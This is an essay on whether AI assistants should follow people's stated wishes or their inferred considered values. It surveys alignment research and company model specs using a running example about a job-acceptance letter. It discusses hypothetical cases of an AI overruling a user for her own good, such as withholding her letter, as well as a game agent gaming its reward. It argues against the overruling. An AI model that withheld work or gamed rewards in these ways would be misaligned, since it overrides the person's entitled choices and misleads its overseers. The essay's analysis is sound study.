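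Companies use ratings of this kind to train *preference models*, programs that predict which of several answers people would prefer and that help train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations with Claude's help, designed to lead a chatbot to take over somebody's judgement. They generated up to 32 replies to each and had a preference model choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply took over the person's judgement. So the preference model neither rewarded nor discouraged this behaviour, although the raw ratings suggest it would reward it.

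The rates are uncertain because one version of Claude did the classifying. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. With only four levels, this is a weak test, since a program that labelled every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe ones. Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate can distort their count. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1 in 5,000 conversations as severe, those errors would make up about 40 per cent of the cases behind the figure of 1 in 2,100. Other errors lower the rates, since an earlier filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the problems they studied.

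Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found no case in which someone had clearly made an inauthentic value judgement. They rightly don't treat this as good news, because the method would detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.

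Calling a judgement inauthentic also assumes that the person already had values it conflicts with. Sometimes there may be none, and better classifiers would not solve that problem. If Ana has never thought about whether security matters more to her than independence, and Claude persuades her one evening that it does, she may have had no earlier value for the new one to replace. She might have come to the same view after a month in the law office, or to the opposite one, and the transcript would look the same either way.

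## Should a machine act on stated wishes or on considered values?

Suppose a law firm has offered Ana a job, and she tells her AI assistant to write the acceptance letter. The assistant has records of earlier conversations in which she said she dreads the work and that turning down the job would disappoint her parents. It also has her diary, which is full of evenings spent teaching. The assistant's designers have to decide whether any of this should affect how it responds to her request.

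### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets that designers might give a machine. They would lead to different responses to Ana:

| Target | What the assistant follows | What it does about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words of the request | Writes it, even if she has mistyped the name of the firm |
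| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request | Writes to the right firm in a suitable tone |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Holds the letter back, because her evenings point to teaching |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Estimates what she would choose if she knew both jobs well, and acts on that |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Compares what each job would do to her health, friendships and independence |
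| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Checks, for instance, whether she has already promised to join a school |

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, finds a problem with each. Hardly any researchers want machines to obey literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids this, but Ana may mean exactly what she says and still be misinformed about the job. Revealed preferences include wishes to harm oneself or other people, as well as wishes that have adapted to poor circumstances. A machine can also learn little from them about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies, and Ana has never chosen a career before.

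Relying on informed preferences removes some mistakes, but Gabriel agrees with Hume that a fully informed person could still want to harm herself. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends it rules out. Gabriel thinks there is less disagreement about people's interests, because most accounts include things like health, education and relationships. That agreement would be enough to stop an assistant from helping with self-harm, but it would not help much in choosing between two decent careers. Something can also be in Ana's interest and still wrong somebody else.

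Gabriel prefers the last target. He uses "values" in a moral sense, whereas Ana's considered values include whatever she finds worth pursuing in her own life. He thinks moral principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm others, so an assistant that followed it would write Ana's letter whether or not law suited her. Gabriel wants designers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Ana might well endorse a rule that assistants should follow people's instructions about their own careers, even if on further reflection she would not endorse going into law.

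### What Fred would want

The best-known proposal to go beyond stated wishes is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

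Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful machine should first work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would extrapolate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together rather than alone. Making people more like who they wish they were goes beyond correcting their factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

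The machine would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, which for Yudkowsky is not the same as a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He describes three things that should make the machine more cautious:

- *Spread*: the extrapolation could go several ways, and nobody can predict which.
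- *Muddle*: the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance*: the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now.

As uncertainty about what people would value grows, the case for doing something should weaken faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation of people's values became too chaotic, the machine should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

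### A method or a definition

Fred's extrapolated self is very like an ideal adviser, but philosophers mostly used the adviser to say what a person's good is, while Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a programmer could start to build. A chess programmer, for example, needs an instruction like "find moves that lead to checkmate", because "make good moves" gives him nothing to work on. Similarly, a machine could model how a person decides, separate his values from his beliefs, replace his beliefs with more accurate ones and run the model again. The man who was about to drink petrol would then put down the glass. Ana would be harder to model, because her sense that law is glamorous is partly a belief about lawyers and partly a liking for them.

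Yudkowsky calls his procedure only an "initial dynamic", which could rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. But in a mailing-list post he also wrote that the collective volition would itself decide on the machine's code, rather than being something external that a separate machine tries to satisfy. If so, nothing outside the procedure could correct it once it was running, and an early mistake about how to extrapolate might carry over into whatever replaced it. The procedure's results would then be treated almost as if they were correct by definition, even if its designers called it only a starting point.

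Some objections to ideal advisers are weaker when the advisers are used only as a method for finding the good. Enoch asked why a subjectivist should idealise at all, but someone looking for the good has an obvious reason to consult better-informed wishes. Ana's ideal selves may disagree, but a machine that finds wide disagreement among them can leave the choice to her. The method may then offer no help on the questions where she most wants it.

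Sobel's worry about comparing many lives partly applies to machines. A program could predict each life separately and keep all the results, so it wouldn't have to forget one life to appreciate the next. But its designers would have to decide how far it should share the feelings it predicts. A model that fully shared a heroin addict's craving might recommend heroin. If it judged the craving by the person's present values, it would keep whatever is wrong with those values, such as Ana's impatience. Rosati's objection that a person may have no reason to care what her adviser wants applies fully. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures this problem, but he gives no rule for how much is too much.

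### The case against preferences

Everything so far starts from preferences, even if a machine has to correct them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues (2024) argue that designers should not treat preferences as basic. They call the usual approach *preferentist*, because it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately and that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible. They propose instead that a machine should meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. That gives a sensible answer about Ana's letter, since a good secretary would write it and a good careers adviser would first ask her about it. But people use the same chatbot as both, often in one conversation.

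*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest version of the complaint. When someone puts her career before her relationships, her preference looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Ana's ranking of law over teaching likewise doesn't show whether she likes arguing cases or fears her parents. Edelman and colleagues argue, against economists who would purify such preferences, that the ranking doesn't determine what counts as full information or which choices to set aside as products of addiction. Every repair therefore depends on some view of what matters that comes from outside the ranking.

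A defender of preferences could describe the options in more detail, so that taking the law job out of ambition and taking it out of fear count as different options. Edelman and colleagues answer that there would then be too many options to manage. This practical objection doesn't refute the defence, but it is serious for anyone who has to build the machine.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and report that 79 per cent never define or describe values, while 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them. They collected papers that cited four well-known ones, at least three of which describe training machines on human preferences or feedback. We should expect a high share from such a sample, and it may not hold for the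 field as a whole.

The readers also disagreed about several of the questions. Pairs of readers agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The finding that 53 per cent of papers treated values as fixed therefore deserves little weight. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and predate most of the alternatives below.

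### Asking people what they attend to

Edelman and colleagues want machines to use what they call *thick* models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she cares about. Such an assistant would respond to an interest in "healthy living" by asking whether she cares about enjoying exercise or about her blood tests, instead of treating healthy living as a target to maximise. They warn that an assistant that serves expressed wishes will reinforce impulses people later reject, while one that guesses at people's "true" values may read its own interpretation into what they do.

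Their main example comes from an earlier project by some of them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how it should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The researchers combine the judgements into a *moral graph*, a network in which the values people most often see as wiser rank highest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not rank highest.

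This is encouraging, but people can find a procedure fair even when it misses what they care about. Some participants began with a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended by considering whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Edelman and colleagues think the interview got past a slogan to the value behind it. A devout participant might say that the Bible's authority *was* the value, and that the interview replaced it with something milder. The format does not prescribe which values people should hold, but it limits what can count as a value. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

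Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a similar idea on individuals. Their system learns what one person means by a value such as respect. It works in stages:

1. The person watches a few varied examples of a machine's behaviour and explains why each one is or is not respectful.
2. A language model suggests which features she seems to be using, and others she might consider. She accepts or rejects these and can revise her view.
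3. The system asks her about a further example, the one it is least sure how she would judge.
4. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

For the third stage, the system measures its uncertainty as U = 1 − |p − q|, where p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q the probability it gives to "disrespectful". U is 0.9 if these are 0.55 and 0.45, but only 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05, in which case there is little point in asking.

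In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent in a simple computer game behaved respectfully while it picked apples near other agents' orchards. The second asked nine people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Blair and colleagues compared their system with one that used people's explanations but had no reflective conversation, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's own answers:

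| Method | Apple game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 answers | 59% | 79% |

The figures show the percentage of a person's judgements that each method predicted correctly, adjusted in the first study because one answer was more common. Conversation improved prediction in both studies, although the second result is tentative because it comes from only nine people. In the car study, collecting more answers would have worked better. The two conversational systems needed only four to six examples per person, which is useful when someone won't go through thirty.

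Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that structured reflection is beneficial, but the order of events allows another explanation. People had the conversation before they gave the test answers, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. A program that has just influenced someone's opinion should be better at predicting it. The experiment cannot distinguish learning a considered value from helping to produce one. To do that, researchers would need to vary the suggestions at random and see whether people still reached similar definitions.

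### Limits on how far a machine may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that machines will influence what people want and try to limit that influence. In their model a person's preferences are part of the situation that the machine's actions change, along with her beliefs and the outside world. The machine tries to improve her well-being, subject to several constraints. One is *reflective endorsement*:

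D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens over the period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

A machine could meet this constraint by changing Ana until she approved of whatever it had done. Sidgwick's contented pig would also meet it. Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence. They compare the preferences a person could be expected to have with the machine to those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and cap the difference at each step and in total. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for teaching to 1 for law, Ana's preference would be at 0.5 after a month on her own and at 0.8 after a month with the assistant. A cap of 0.1 would rule that assistant out, because the difference is 0.3.

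The cap has two weaknesses. First, it treats a month of good advice and a month of manipulation alike if they move Ana equally far. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem, saying that the baseline is unsuitable when a person is already on course for something like addiction. Second, the formula compares *average* expected preferences. If an assistant is equally likely to turn Ana into a passionate lawyer (1) or a passionate teacher (0), the average stays at 0.5, so by this measure it has had no influence on her. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix that.

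Kanwal and Tran also propose that the less certain a machine is of what a person wants, the more it should do to preserve her options. This seems right, and it would improve the other constraints. But nobody has tested any of them, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, influence or even the preferences themselves.

### What two companies tell their chatbots

AI companies have to decide how their systems should act before these questions are settled. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to look beyond a person's literal request to her underlying goals and to care about her long-term well-being. It also tells Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life and not to be paternalistic. Under the constitution, whether it is all right for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether she would endorse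 that reliance on reflection. Anthropic does not commit Claude to one ethical theory, and asks it to treat moral questions as open and to stay uncertain between different views.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a simpler procedure for similar cases. If a request seems to conflict with someone's longer-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and then respect that person's decision. Under either document, Ana would probably get her letter along with a sentence or two about what she had said before. Anthropic leaves more to the chatbot's judgement of what would be good for her, while OpenAI is more explicit that the decision is hers.

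Edelman and colleagues criticise this way of guiding a machine. They class the Model Spec and Anthropic's earlier constitutional method as "values-as-text", meaning that the companies write down principles and rely on the model to interpret them. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the text does not settle whether being helpful means giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. The criticism is fair, although a thick model would also need somebody to decide how much the student's learning matters compared with what she asked for. A published text at least lets outsiders see what a company claims to be aiming at, but it is not evidence that the model behaves accordingly. Smart and colleagues point out that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on the company's claims about their values, which nobody had independently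 evaluated.

### Overruling people for their own good

The main objection to acting on considered values is that it lets a machine, or the company that made it, overrule people while claiming to act for them. Suppose the assistant withholds Ana's letter because it predicts that she would want to teach after more thought. She can't easily prove it wrong, since she hasn't done that thinking yet and the assistant could treat her protests as a sign that she needs to. A company that earned a fee from law firms might conclude, out of self-interest, that its users' considered values favoured law. A widely used chatbot with a mistaken theory of what people really want would also mislead millions of people, compared with the few dozen clients misled by a careers adviser with the same theory.

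Defenders of considered values can answer that literal obedience fails people too. A machine that does exactly what it is told gives the gambler another loan and Fred an empty box. It also isn't neutral between the influences on a person, because it serves whoever shaped her wishes before she typed them. That may be Ana's parents in her case, and an advertiser or the chatbot itself in someone else's.

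This answer shows that a stated wish can be a bad guide to what someone values, but not that a machine's guess is a better one. The assistant's evidence about Ana is a diary and some complaints, and people complain about jobs they love. That is enough evidence for the assistant to ask her a question, but not to decide for her.

Yudkowsky, who wanted a machine to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, draws a similar line for ordinary help. He thinks a friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and interfere too readily. If Fred, the person being helped in his example, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He makes an exception for deadly wishes, and considers a genie that explains the danger and then grants the wish anyway to be doing something little better than murder. An assistant that writes letters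 is much more like the friend. One that controlled a power station or could order dangerous chemicals would be more like the genie, and many of its refusals would be based on the danger to other people, which Mill's principle already covers.

For most requests, the assistant can take a middle course by asking first, explaining its concern and keeping the choice reversible. It can draft the letter without sending it, mention that Ana said last week that she dreaded the work, and offer to ask the firm for a few more days. It should do this more often when more is at stake. On the figures used earlier, taking the law post when independence matters most to her would leave Ana 5 points worse off. If a question annoys her by 0.01 points, it is worth asking whenever it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing that mistake. If the wrong sandwich would leave her 0.02 points worse off, the chance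 would have to be more than one half, so the assistant should order lunch without asking.

The middle course does not cover every case. Someone who gambles at night may say yes to every question at two in the morning. But if she told the assistant at breakfast to block the site and ignore her later requests, it can refuse her without inferring anything about her deeper values. It is choosing between two of her stated wishes, and she meant the first to override the second. Designers could let people give such instructions in advance, with a delay before they can cancel them. This would not help people who don't foresee the problem, and for them a warning may be the most an assistant can properly offer.

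Questions also influence people, as Blair and colleagues' participants found. "Are you sure, given how much you dread it?" pushes Ana toward teaching, while "Shall I send it?" doesn't prompt her to think. The assistant could ask what made her decide to accept and offer to show her the earlier remarks. She might answer that she knows she would enjoy teaching more but would rather not disappoint her parents. Her diary could not have shown this reason, and the assistant should then send the letter.
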